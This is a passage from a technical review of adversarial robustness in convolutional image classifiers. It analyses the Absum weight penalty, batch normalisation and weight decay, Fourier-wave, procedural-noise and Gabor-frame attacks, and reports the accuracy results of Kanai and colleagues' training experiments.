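The step from non-negative inputs to the all-ones input isn't a derivation in the strict sense, because all ones is generally not the worst non-negative input. Let $P$ be the sum of a filter's positive weights and $N$ the sum of the absolute values of its negative ones. For inputs between 0 and 1, the largest positive output is $P$, which occurs when the inputs under the positive weights are 1 and the others 0. The largest negative output is $-N$. The correct norm for non-negative inputs is therefore

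$$\max(P,N)=\tfrac12\Big(\sum|k|+\Big|\sum k\Big|\Big)$$

which is halfway between the L1 quantity and the Absum quantity. For the Laplacian it is 4, and a single bright pixel on a black background produces it. Absum gives 0. The premise of non-negative inputs, taken at face value, justifies a penalty somewhat weaker than L1, but not one that ignores the Laplacian altogether.

Absum restricts a filter less than weight decay or L1 does. An Absum penalty of zero requires only that the filter's weights sum to zero, which leaves $h^2-1$ free dimensions in an $h \times h$ filter, or eight in a 3 by 3 filter. With weight decay or L1, a penalty of zero requires every weight to be zero. Absum is also less restrictive than L1 at small non-zero penalties, because every filter whose absolute weights add up to at most $c$ also has a sum between $-c$ and $c$, while many others meet only the second condition.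 With two weights, L1 confines the filter to a diamond around the origin, and Absum confines it to an endless strip that contains the diamond. Kanai and colleagues expect a network to reach a lower training loss with Absum than with L1 when $\lambda$ is large.

Absum penalises only the sum of a filter's weights, so it does not limit their size. If training multiplies the Laplacian by 100, the penalty stays at zero while the response to the checkerboard rises from 8 to 800. A 1 by 1 filter has only one weight, which is also its sum, so Absum and L1 are the same penalty for such filters. Many residual networks have 1 by 1 convolutions on the skip paths where the number of channels changes, and a strong enough Absum penalty would push those weights to zero and block the paths.

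### What a zero sum does to slow waves

Absum directly limits only the zero-frequency response, but a 3 by 3 filter responds similarly to neighbouring frequencies. If its weights sum to zero, its response to a wave with one cycle across 32 pixels is at most 0.2 times the sum of its absolute weights. The one-row filter −1, 0, 1, which detects vertical edges, comes close to this limit, with responses of 0.39, 0.77 and 2 to waves with one, two and eight cycles. A zero sum therefore protects against the slowest waves, as long as something else keeps the weights from growing, but the protection fades quickly as the frequency rises.

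A zero-sum filter's protection against patterns that are low-frequency in the image also fades with depth, until hardly any remains. After the network has reduced a 32 by 32 image to 4 by 4 positions, a wave with one cycle across the image completes that cycle in four steps instead of 32, so the Laplacian's response to it rises from 0.04 to 2.

Zero padding also weakens the effect. On a zero-padded grid, the Laplacian of a uniformly bright input is zero in the interior. At the edges, one negatively weighted neighbour is missing, so the output equals the input. At the corners, two are missing, so the output is twice the input. On the small grids deep in a network, most positions are at an edge or corner.

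Small filter sums can add up in a layer with many channels. If each of the 64 filters feeding an output channel has a sum of 0.1, the same uniform shift in all 64 input channels comes out 6.4 times as strong. Absum also penalises positive and negative sums that cancel each other, although these may do no harm. It adds up the absolute entries of the layer's zero-frequency matrix, and the layer can amplify any combination of uniform shifts by at most this total. When the total is zero, the convolution removes all uniform shifts, apart from border effects, and only a skip connection can carry them past it.

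### The three-case update

The absolute value has a kink at zero, where ordinary gradient descent tends to jump back and forth. Kanai and colleagues therefore alternate two operations. They take a normal gradient step on the training loss, then replace each filter $k$ with the filter $u$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|u-k\|^2+s\,\Big|\sum u\Big|$$

where $s$ is the learning rate times $\lambda$. This second operation is a proximal step, and for Absum it has an exact solution with three cases:

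$$u=\begin{cases}k+s\mathbf 1 & \text{if } \sum k<-h^2s\\[2pt] k-\dfrac{\sum k}{h^2}\mathbf 1 & \text{if } -h^2s\le\sum k\le h^2s\\[6pt] k-s\mathbf 1 & \text{if } \sum k>h^2s\end{cases}$$

With nine weights and $s=0.01$, the threshold is 0.09. If the weights sum to 0.9, each falls by 0.01 and the sum becomes 0.81. If they sum to 0.05, each falls by about 0.0056 and the sum becomes exactly 0. This value of $s$ is realistic, since Kanai and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, and the $\lambda$ that gave the best average accuracy against single waves was also 0.1.

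The three penalties with a simple update behave quite differently at this step size:

- Weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.98, so a sum of 0.05 becomes 0.049 and never quite reaches zero.
- A proximal L1 step moves each weight 0.01 towards zero. On nine weights of 0.1 it does exactly what Absum does, but it also shrinks the Laplacian's centre to 3.99 and its neighbours to −0.99.
- Absum leaves the Laplacian alone.

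Every Absum step changes all nine of a filter's weights by the same amount, which is equivalent to adding or subtracting a small multiple of the averaging filter. The averaging filter passes mainly low frequencies, so each step mainly changes the filter's responses to low frequencies. The step lowers the response at zero frequency, but its effect at any other frequency depends on the phase, since subtracting one wave from another can weaken or strengthen it.

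The penalty is convex and the formula solves the proximal problem exactly, but neither fact guarantees that training ends at a good network, because the training loss of a deep network is not convex. Kanai and colleagues rely on their experiments to show that it does. The proximal step takes about one operation per weight, as do weight decay and L1.

### The premise of non-negative inputs

The assumption that activations are non-negative is sound for most of the network. In the residual block that Kanai and colleagues describe, both convolutions receive the output of a ReLU. The first layer is different because it receives the image, with the attacker's wave added. Kanai and colleagues standardised MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the darker pixels reach the first filters as negative numbers.

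A more general objection, which applies to every layer, is that robustness depends on the change an attack causes, and the difference between two non-negative numbers can have either sign. Suppose all activations in a channel are 0.5 and an attack turns them into a checkerboard of 0.4 and 0.6. All values remain positive, but the change alternates between −0.1 and +0.1, and the Laplacian amplifies it eightfold, to a magnitude of 0.8. When activations are far enough above zero, the ReLU does not restrict the change, and the ordinary infinity norm is the right measure of what a small attack can do. Where an activation is exactly zero, it can only increase. Real channels contain both kinds of position, so the true worst case lies between these two extremes and varies from image to image.

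There is a better argument for controlling the zero-frequency response, though Kanai and colleagues do not derive Absum from it. When a ReLU cuts off half of a strong wave, it turns part of the wave into a uniform shift, which a following layer with zero-sum filters removes. Non-negative activations also always have their largest Fourier coefficient at zero frequency, so a filter's response to uniform inputs strongly affects its output. These points make it plausible that Absum helps against more than uniform brightness changes, but neither gives a bound, so how much it helps has to be measured in experiments.

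### Batch normalisation and the size of the weights

All the bounds so far depend on the size of a filter's weights. In a network with batch normalisation, that size has little effect on the output, because halving a filter's weights also halves the standard deviation by which normalisation divides. Halving the weights would therefore reduce the weight decay, L1 and Absum penalties without making the network more robust to attack.

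van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, drew the consequence for weight decay. If $L$ is the training loss without the penalty, then for any positive $\alpha$

$$L(\alpha w)+\lambda\|\alpha w\|^2=L(w)+\lambda\alpha^2\|w\|^2$$

The penalty can be made as small as one likes without changing the function that the network computes, so it does not favour simpler functions. It does change the course of training. When the weights are half as long, the gradient is twice as large, and a step of a given length turns the weight vector twice as far. The weights therefore change direction four times as fast. The effective learning rate is

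$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the nominal one. Random gradient steps lengthen the weights and decay shortens them. In van Laarhoven's simplified model the two balance when the length is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, which makes the effective rate proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. (The paper prints $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, which does not follow from its own formulas.) With no decay at all, the weights keep growing and learning slows towards a halt. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to length 1 after every update of a small CIFAR-10 network, the choice of $\lambda$ made almost no difference to the test error unless $\lambda$ was large.

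Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested the explanation more directly. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 without weight decay and, after each epoch, rescaled every convolution layer's weights to the length they had at the same point in a run with weight decay. Although rescaling cannot change the network's predictions, it closed almost the entire gap in test accuracy between the two runs. Separately switching decay on or off in the final layer made no apparent difference, even though this is the only layer without normalisation and so the only one where decay limits the function.

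Consistent with this, *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) later found that stronger weight decay acts like a higher learning rate when researchers average the weights of separately trained networks, but that this trend is absent in a network without normalisation layers.

Weight decay may still affect robustness in networks with normalisation, because it changes the effective learning rate and therefore the filters the network learns. But this effect is indirect, and the Frobenius bound can't be used to predict whether it increases or reduces robustness. Tanay and Griffin's argument also fails in layers followed by normalisation, because it depends on the length of the weights setting the scale of the output, and normalisation removes that dependence.

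### Why strong decay fails in normalised networks

Kanai and colleagues say that strong weight decay and L1 fail because a large $\lambda$ forces the weights so close to zero that the network can no longer fit the data. This explanation is reasonable for their small MNIST network, which they describe without batch normalisation. It is less convincing for weight decay in the ResNet-18 they used on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, where they penalised only the convolution filters. The batch normalisation scales $\gamma$ were unpenalised, and a network with filters a tenth as large can compute nearly the same function.

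Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) describe another mechanism in *Weight-norm Criticality*. They prove that when the weights before a normalisation layer shrink by some factor, the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights grows by the square of that factor, so halving the weights quadruples the curvature. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, so at a given learning rate, training becomes unstable if the weight norm falls too low. In their experiments, the training loss of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 jumped more often as they strengthened the weight decay. In fully connected networks on MNIST, the loss jumped only with normalisation. The same instability may limit weight decay in Kanai and colleagues' ResNet-18, although nobody appears to have checked.

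The rule that weight size does not matter has two exceptions. First, normalisation adds a small constant $\epsilon$, commonly 0.00001, to the variance. Once a channel's standard deviation falls to about 0.003, the constant is as large as the variance and the output shrinks. Second, an L1 penalty can set all of a channel's weights to exactly zero, which rescaling cannot undo. Unlike a weight-decay step, L1 also changes the proportions between weights.

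### What survives rescaling

Normalisation preserves any property that depends only on the proportions between weights. A zero sum is one such property, because multiplying every weight in a filter by the same number leaves the sum at zero. If all the filters feeding a channel sum to zero, the convolution and the normalisation together ignore uniform shifts, whatever $\gamma$ is. This is the best theoretical reason to prefer Absum to weight decay in a modern network, and it does not depend on the argument about non-negative inputs.

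With normalisation, this limit holds only for filters whose weights sum to exactly zero. A filter with a sum of 0.9 can lower its penalty to 0.09 by shrinking tenfold, and normalisation then restores its old response. In practice, training is unlikely to shrink the filter this way. When the loss doesn't depend on the weights' length, its gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so gradient steps lengthen them if anything. The Absum step removes the filter's average and leaves the zero-sum part unchanged. Weight decay does shrink the weights, but a fixed Absum step then becomes larger relative to them and removes the average sooner.

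Normalisation undoes only part of the effect of spectral norm clipping. It cancels the division of a whole layer by a constant, but lowering only the largest singular values also flattens the responses, and later rescaling cannot reverse that. Clipping the Laplacian to 4, for example, reduces the ratio of its peak response to its root-mean-square response from 1.79 to 1.26. This fits the finding of Sedghi and colleagues that clipping improved test accuracy even in a network with batch normalisation.

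The cap itself, however, does not hold for the two steps combined. On its own, a trained normalisation layer has a largest singular value of

$$\max_c\frac{|\gamma_c|}{\sqrt{s_c^2+\epsilon}}$$

taken over its channels $c$, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, also note in a list of such norms. It can be well above 1. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, clipped the convolution in a two-layer MNIST network to ever smaller values and found that the norm of the normalisation layer grew as the cap fell. The norm of the two combined decreased only slightly. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with every convolution clipped to 1, some convolutions together with their normalisation had norms far above 1.

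FastClip can treat a convolution and its normalisation layer as one linear operation and cap the norm of that operation. In the three layers plotted in the thesis, this combined norm moved towards the target of 1, even though the normalisation layer's own norm sometimes grew to about 10. Another option is to clip the normalisation layers separately, but the product of the two caps can greatly overestimate the combined norm, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that the extra constraint hindered training.

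## Attack studies with waves, low-frequency noise and structured patterns

Theory predicts that some waves disturb a convolutional network more than others, but it does not identify those waves in a trained network or predict how often they change its answer. Researchers have measured both by attacking normally trained networks and some with defences. They did not train the same network with and without a weight penalty, so their results show weaknesses but not whether a penalty removes them.

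### One wave for every image

In the single Fourier attack of Tsuzuku and Sato, the attacker picks a frequency, with $u$ cycles down the image and $v$ across, and adds a multiple of

$$\cos\theta_{r,s}+\sin\theta_{r,s},\qquad \theta_{r,s}=\frac{2\pi(ur+vs)}{N}$$

to every colour channel at row $r$ and column $s$ of an $N$ by $N$ image. The budget determines the multiple, and a last step trims pixel values that leave the valid range. Because the formula fixes where the wave starts, the attacker has only $u$ and $v$ to choose.

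To choose the frequencies, the attacker submits a batch of images with and without a wave, counts how many predicted labels change, and repeats this for every frequency. A 32 by 32 image has about 500 distinct frequencies and a 224 by 224 image about 25,000, so a full search takes many queries. To use fewer queries, Tsuzuku and Sato suggest Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose what to try next.

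They attacked four kinds of convolutional network on small images, with a budget of 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 30/255 on the other datasets. Each cell below gives the percentage of predictions that changed, first under random noise and then under the most damaging wave:

| Dataset | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 → 63.3 | 8.1 → 82.3 | 6.8 → 72.2 | 5.4 → 50.7 |
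| CIFAR-100 | 13.0 → 83.4 | 26.4 → 93.7 | 25.9 → 95.8 | 22.5 → 72.3 |
| SVHN | 3.1 → 64.9 | 5.2 → 90.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 4.6 → 50.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5.4 → 12.5 | 11.4 → 48.1 | 8.3 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 56.9 |
| MNIST | 0.1 → 0.4 | 55.8 → 90.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.2 |

The wave's strength does not explain the gap. Uniform noise within the same limit has a root-mean-square change only about a fifth smaller than the wave's. Tsuzuku and Sato also tried raising a single pixel to full brightness, which changed almost no predictions. On CIFAR-10, that perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 1.7, compared with about 1.5 for the wave.

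Two results are odd. The Wide ResNet trained on MNIST changed more than half its predictions under plain noise, so the 90.2% it changed under waves cannot be attributed to waves alone. The VGG network trained on SVHN changed none under either attack, which Tsuzuku and Sato do not discuss. The network may be robust, but one that gives every image the same label would get the same score, and Kanai and colleagues found such networks on SVHN.

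For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Tsuzuku and Sato used one wave for all images and all four networks:

| Attack | Budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Wave | 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
| Square-edged wave | 20/255 | 74.1 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 62.5 |
| Wave | 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
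| Earlier universal perturbations | 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |

They chose the wave by its average fool ratio on these same four networks, so the result shows that the networks share a weakness, but not that the wave would work on a network the attacker had never queried. The earlier universal perturbations, computed by an optimiser with full access to a network, were more effective at 10/255. The square-edged wave carries twice the energy of the smooth one within the same budget and did much better on GoogLeNet, yet it did slightly worse on ResNet-50 and DenseNet.

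On ImageNet, the networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies, also sensitive to low ones, and relatively robust to high ones. The earlier universal perturbations had a similar spectrum. On the smaller datasets, the sensitive frequencies varied with the dataset and the architecture. The single Fourier attack is therefore not purely low-frequency, which matters for Absum because it directly limits only the response at zero frequency. The fully connected networks that Tsuzuku and Sato tested for comparison mostly had no such sensitive frequencies.

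### Gradient attacks restricted to low frequencies

An attacker can also compute a separate perturbation for each image and restrict it to certain frequencies. By 2018 several researchers had found that smooth perturbations worked well, but this might have been because smoothing leaves the attack fewer values to optimise, rather than because of the low frequencies themselves. Yash Sharma, Gavin Ding and Marcus Brubaker separated the two explanations in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*.

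They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. They applied a mask that set most of the perturbation's coefficients to zero, both during and after the attack. One mask kept an $n$ by $n$ block of the lowest frequencies. Three others kept the same number of coefficients, chosen from the middle frequencies, from the highest frequencies or at random. With $n=128$ on a 299 by 299 image, each mask kept about 18% of the coefficients.

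"Low frequency" covers a wide range here. The mask with $n=128$ allows waves of up to 64 cycles across the image, or stripes that repeat about every five pixels. Only the smallest mask, with $n=32$, restricts the attack to wavelengths of at least 19 pixels.

The attack was PGD with momentum, which averages the current gradient with earlier ones. Its budget was 16/255 when any wrong label counted and 32/255 when the network had to give one particular wrong label. Sharma and his co-authors ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They targeted an undefended NASNet-Large and an Inception-ResNet-v2 hardened by ensemble adversarial training, which takes its training attacks from several other networks. They also tested the hardened network behind the preprocessing steps of the four best defences from a 2017 competition: a learned denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric transformations,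 and median smoothing.

The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks in every comparison, so a smaller search space was not the explanation. Whether it beat the unrestricted attack depended on the target:

- **Undefended network, full access.** The restriction made the attack weaker.
- **Hardened network, full access.** It helped when the attack had only one step or had to produce a particular label. It did not help with ten steps and any wrong label allowed, because the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently.
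- **Hardened network with preprocessing.** Perturbations computed on the hardened network alone were far more effective when restricted to low frequencies. The denoiser, which had won the competition, gave no protection against them at all.
- **Transfer to the defended networks.** It helped considerably when any wrong label counted. Attacks that aimed for a particular label failed to transfer with or without it.
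- **Transfer between undefended networks.** It brought no improvement.

The defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one. According to the summary by RBC Borealis, the institute where the three worked, the study was done because attack algorithms had almost always produced high-frequency perturbations, so defences designed against them might not protect against low-frequency ones. The results are consistent with this, but they do not show whether robustness at low frequencies is inherently hard to achieve or whether training included too few low-frequency attacks.

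Under the same per-pixel limit of 16/255, smooth perturbations are also more conspicuous than fine-grained ones. With $n=128$ or less, they were visible, though people would still recognise the photographs.

### Procedural noise

Computer-graphics programs use short formulas, known as procedural noise, to generate textures such as marble or clouds. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) used two of these formulas to generate universal perturbations in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*.

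Gabor noise scatters many copies of a small striped patch over the image. Perlin noise interpolates smoothly between random values on a grid, and Co and colleagues then passed the result $S$ through a sine function:

$$G(x,y)=\sin\big(2\pi\phi\,S(x,y)\big)$$

A larger $\phi$ gives thinner, more closely packed bands. Each kind of noise has four adjustable parameters, whereas a 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 values.

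Co and colleagues drew 1,000 random patterns of each kind and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. Inception v3 misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered photographs. A typical pattern of random noise raised the error rate to 27.0%, the median Gabor pattern to 49.1%, and the median Perlin pattern to 57.7%. The most effective Perlin pattern raised it to 73.2%.

That same Perlin pattern caused error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50, 58.2% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 45.9% on a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training. Both versions of Inception-ResNet-v2 had an error rate of 20.1% on unaltered photographs, so the training reduced the increase in error from the pattern from 38 percentage points to 26. An attacker who could try all 1,000 Perlin patterns on each photograph found one that fooled the adversarially trained network for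 79.4% of the photographs.

The most effective patterns depended on the kind of noise and on the network. With Gabor noise, wider stripes caused more errors on all five networks, and the correlation between stripe width and error was strongest on the adversarially trained network, at 0.90. With Perlin noise, thinner bands caused more errors on the other four networks, while the adversarially trained network was more susceptible to wide bands. Co and colleagues suspect that its training attacks were mostly high-frequency, an explanation Sharma and his co-authors also favour. But both studies tested an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training, so their agreement is weak evidence about other forms of adversarial training.

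Co and colleagues use "frequency" to mean how closely edges follow one another, which differs from Fourier frequency. A wide stripe with sharp edges, for example, also contains high Fourier frequencies. Their correlations show only overall trends and could miss a peak in the middle of the range, such as the one Tsuzuku and Sato found.

Co and colleagues also used Bayesian optimisation, as Tsuzuku and Sato had suggested for waves, to choose the noise parameters. Using only 50 photographs, they found a Perlin pattern that caused errors on 71.4% of the 5,000 test photographs. The search settled within 100 trials, each of which involved submitting all 50 photographs to the network. They tested one defence, a median filter in front of a retrained Inception v3, which lowered average error rates by 13 to 17 percentage points for Perlin noise and 7 to 11 for Gabor noise. They argue that regularising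 a network may be more efficient than training it against every kind of attack, and suggest penalising its input gradients, but they did not test any such penalty.

### Adversarial training against procedural noise

Later results with another form of adversarial training are more favourable. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, added two noise types. Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise, and Worley noise shades each pixel by its distance to the nearest of several random points. They applied all four types to defended networks with a budget of about 12/255. The table shows accuracy under attack in percent:

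| Network | Gabor | Perlin | Simplex | Worley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-56 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with PGD | 85.2 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary Inception v3 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 72.9 | 32.3 |
| ImageNet, ensemble adversarial training | 62.4 | 64.7 | 70.6 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet, feature denoising | 63.0 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.3 |

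On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with PGD almost removed the differences between the patterns. Feature denoising, which combines adversarial training with layers that smooth the network's internal values, did the same on ImageNet. But its accuracy was 64.2% even under ordinary Gaussian noise, compared with 78.0% for the undefended network, and it also did worse than the undefended network against Simplex noise.

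This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, whose adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did badly under low-frequency noise. Both results can be right, because procedural patterns with many edges also contain higher frequencies, and the noise strengths differed. Yan and colleagues fixed their patterns in advance, so an attacker who searched for the worst parameters would probably do more damage.

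Some of their figures also depend heavily on the software. In their separate attack experiments, which used different pretrained weights and a different programming framework, Simplex noise with the same budget left an Inception v3 with about 51% accuracy rather than 73%. Simple image filters had no useful effect on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 an edge-preserving filter in front of a VGG-19 kept accuracy at about 86%.

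Structured attacks can also use high frequencies. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) pass each image through a single 3 by 3 filter, optimised once to cause errors, and add the result to the original image. This changed between 30% and 80% of predictions on different ImageNet networks and transferred well between them. The weights of their example filter sum to 0.10, while its response to a one-pixel checkerboard is about 6.3, so it amplifies fine detail far more than smooth shading. Protection against low-frequency waves would therefore not necessarily help against this attack. Their limit on visible change is loose, allowing a root-mean-square change of up to about 25/255, compared with about 14/255 for the smooth 20/255 wave that Tsuzuku and Sato used on ImageNet.

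### Perturbations built from Gabor frames

*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) tested a structured attack on more recent defended networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. The models had undergone adversarial training, some with further defences, and their architectures ranged from convolutional networks to transformers.

A Gabor frame is a large set of overlapping waves, each of which fades in and out across the image. It contains more waves than there are pixels, so the same image has many descriptions in terms of them. Kouni and colleagues do not select high or low frequencies. They use the frame to define which perturbations $\delta$ the attack may use:

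$$\delta^{\top}M\,\delta\le\varepsilon^2$$

The matrix $M$ comes from the frame, with less weight on waves that largely duplicate others. The permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid. The attack takes 20 gradient steps and moves the perturbation back to the ellipsoid whenever a step leaves it.

On the network used to compute it, the attack succeeded about as often as AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is a common test of robustness. On other networks it was much more successful. The table gives average success in percent over all pairs of different networks, with a version of PGD that manipulates Fourier coefficients as a second baseline:

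| Target networks | Baselines' budget | Gabor frame | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 4/255 | 74.5 | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| | 8/255 | 75.4 | 44.0 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, RobustBench | 4/255 | 63.4 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| | 8/255 | 63.5 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 8/255 | 96.5 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| | 16/255 | 96.9 | 89.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, RobustBench | 8/255 | 85.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
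| | 16/255 | 83.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 |

The budgets in the table are per-pixel limits and apply only to the two baselines. Kouni and colleagues instead scaled their ellipsoid so that it has the same volume as the baselines' box of permitted perturbations. Equal volume does not mean equal pixel changes. Suppose the ellipsoid were a sphere. For one colour channel with $n$ pixels, its radius would be about

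$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi e}}\;\varepsilon\approx 0.48\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$$

which is about half the Euclidean length of the largest perturbation in the box. By that measure, the sphere would put the attack at a disadvantage. But on a 32 by 32 channel with $\varepsilon=8/255$, it would also let a single pixel change by about 124/255. A real ellipsoid can be much longer than this sphere in some directions if it is shorter in others. Kouni and colleagues give the formula for the scaling but not the largest pixel change or the typical length of their perturbations.

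The results suggest that the perturbations were large. Doubling the permitted size left the Gabor attack's success rate almost unchanged, while AutoAttack's rose by about 10 percentage points on ImageNet and 20 on the defended CIFAR-100 networks. An attack near the limit of what its budget allows would normally gain from a larger budget. In the example images, however, the Gabor attack scored slightly better on visual similarity to the original than either baseline.

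The paper also has no baseline attack designed to transfer, and Kouni and colleagues do not present their experiments as an exhaustive benchmark. The results are good evidence that recent defended networks still share weaknesses to structured perturbations. They don't show that the Gabor attack would transfer twice as well under the same per-pixel limit. They also don't show that convolution causes the weakness, since the targets included transformers.

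### Removing perturbations with diffusion models

A defence can also clean the image before classification, without changing how the classifier was trained. Amerehi and Healy (2025) tested this in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, using a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. The defence adds a moderate amount of random noise to the incoming image, which should mask the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

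Their attacks altered the strength of an image's Fourier waves, the position of the waves, the pixel values, or combinations of these. An optimiser balanced the classifier's loss against the size of the change, so the attacks had no fixed budget. Averaged over all the attacks on ImageNet, the accuracies in percent were:

| Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Clean, after purification | Attacked, after purification |
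|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 80.5 | 0.9 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 84.6 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 77.3 |

Purification lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 7 percentage points. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a larger drop, scoring 63.9% on clean images, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary network on the same images. Under the frequency attacks, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was only 39.5%, compared with 66.2% with purification.

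However, the robustness comparison favours purification. Amerehi and Healy's attack loss includes the classifier but not the diffusion model, so the attacks ignore the cleaning step. An attacker who knew about this step could look for perturbations that survive it. The figures therefore measure protection against an attacker unaware of the defence.

These results also provide little evidence about low-frequency attacks on convolutional networks, because the perturbations computed for the ResNet-50 were mainly high-frequency. Random noise spreads its strength over all frequencies, so it can hide a faint, fine-grained pattern more easily than it can hide a perturbation concentrated in a single wave, which Amerehi and Healy did not test.

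## Training experiments with weight decay, L1, Absum and spectral norm clipping

Kanai and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have trained the same networks with weight decay, L1, Absum and spectral norm clipping and then attacked them with single waves. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, clipping helped most, followed by Absum, but both lowered clean accuracy. Neither gave useful protection against PGD on colour images without adversarial training. The experiments date from 2019, and later work has repeated only parts of them.

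### Datasets, networks and penalty strengths

Kanai and colleagues used five datasets of small images. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are greyscale, they trained a small network with two convolutional layers (5 by 5 filters, with 10 and 20 output channels) followed by two fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which are in colour, they trained a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation for 350 epochs.

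The researchers tried nine strengths each for weight decay, L1 and Absum, from 10 down to 0.0000001 in factors of ten. For spectral norm clipping, they tried five caps on the largest singular value: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10. Because clipping is slow, they applied it only once every 100 training steps. They applied all four regularisers only to the convolution filters. They also tried limiting the length of each row of a layer's matrix and found this about as effective as weight decay.

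They attacked every test image with each possible wave in turn, using 784 waves for 28 by 28 images and 1,024 for 32 by 32 images. The budget was 80/255 on the greyscale datasets and 10/255 on the colour ones. They report the average accuracy over all waves and the accuracy under the most damaging wave, which is the same for every image.

They trained one network per setting and chose the strengths by accuracy on the attacked test images themselves. Each penalty therefore had nine chances to score well by luck, compared with one for the network with no penalty. Single runs may also vary by several points. On CIFAR-100, a network with a weight decay of 0.000001 had a clean accuracy of 67.1%, compared with 71.9% with no penalty. A penalty that weak should hardly affect training, and weight decay reached 74.6% at its best strength. Differences of a few points between two of these networks may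 therefore be due to chance.

### Accuracy under single waves

On CIFAR-10, with each strength chosen for the highest average accuracy, the results in percent were:

| Regulariser | Strength | Average over waves | Worst wave | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6 | 11.7 | 93.5 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 69.1 | 11.4 | 94.7 |
| L1 | 0.000001 | 66.4 | 15.6 | 93.4 |
| Absum | 0.1 | 79.1 | 53.9 | 89.7 |
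| Spectral norm clipping | cap of 0.5 | 85.6 | 74.0 | 88.4 |

A single well-chosen wave reduced the accuracy of the network trained without a penalty almost to chance. Weight decay improved clean accuracy but made no difference against the worst wave. This fits the theory that, in networks with batch normalisation, weight decay changes the course of training but doesn't limit what the network can compute. L1 had hardly any effect, which is unsurprising at a strength of one millionth.

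At the worst wave, Absum raised accuracy by 42 percentage points and clipping raised it by 62. These gains are far too large to be luck from picking the best of several runs. An average wave reduced the clipped network's accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 10.6 for the Absum network and 26.9 for the one with no penalty.

It is much less clear how much these gains involve low frequencies. Only 49 of the 1,024 waves lie within a radius of 4 around zero frequency, so they have less than 5% of the weight in the average. The uniform shift, the only input whose effect Absum limits directly, is one of the 1,024. An average of 79.1% is therefore compatible with almost any accuracy at the lowest frequencies.

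The worst-wave figure is more useful here because it is the lowest accuracy under any wave. Under any low-frequency wave of this strength, the Absum network classified at least 53.9% of the images correctly, and the clipped network at least 74.0%. But the network with no penalty may also have done well at low frequencies. Kanai and colleagues show the accuracy at each frequency only as a colour map, so we cannot tell how much either regulariser improved low-frequency accuracy.

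They single out only one frequency as a weakness of the weight decay and L1 networks on CIFAR-10, and it is a high one. They number it (17, 17), which by the mirror rule is a wave with 15 cycles in each direction, close to a one-pixel checkerboard. The Absum network kept at least 53.9% accuracy at this frequency too. Absum does not directly limit the response to such a wave, but it may help because zero-sum filters remove the uniform shift that a ReLU produces from part of a strong wave. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

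On the other four datasets the differences were mostly smaller. Each cell gives the average over waves, the accuracy under the worst wave and the clean accuracy, in percent:

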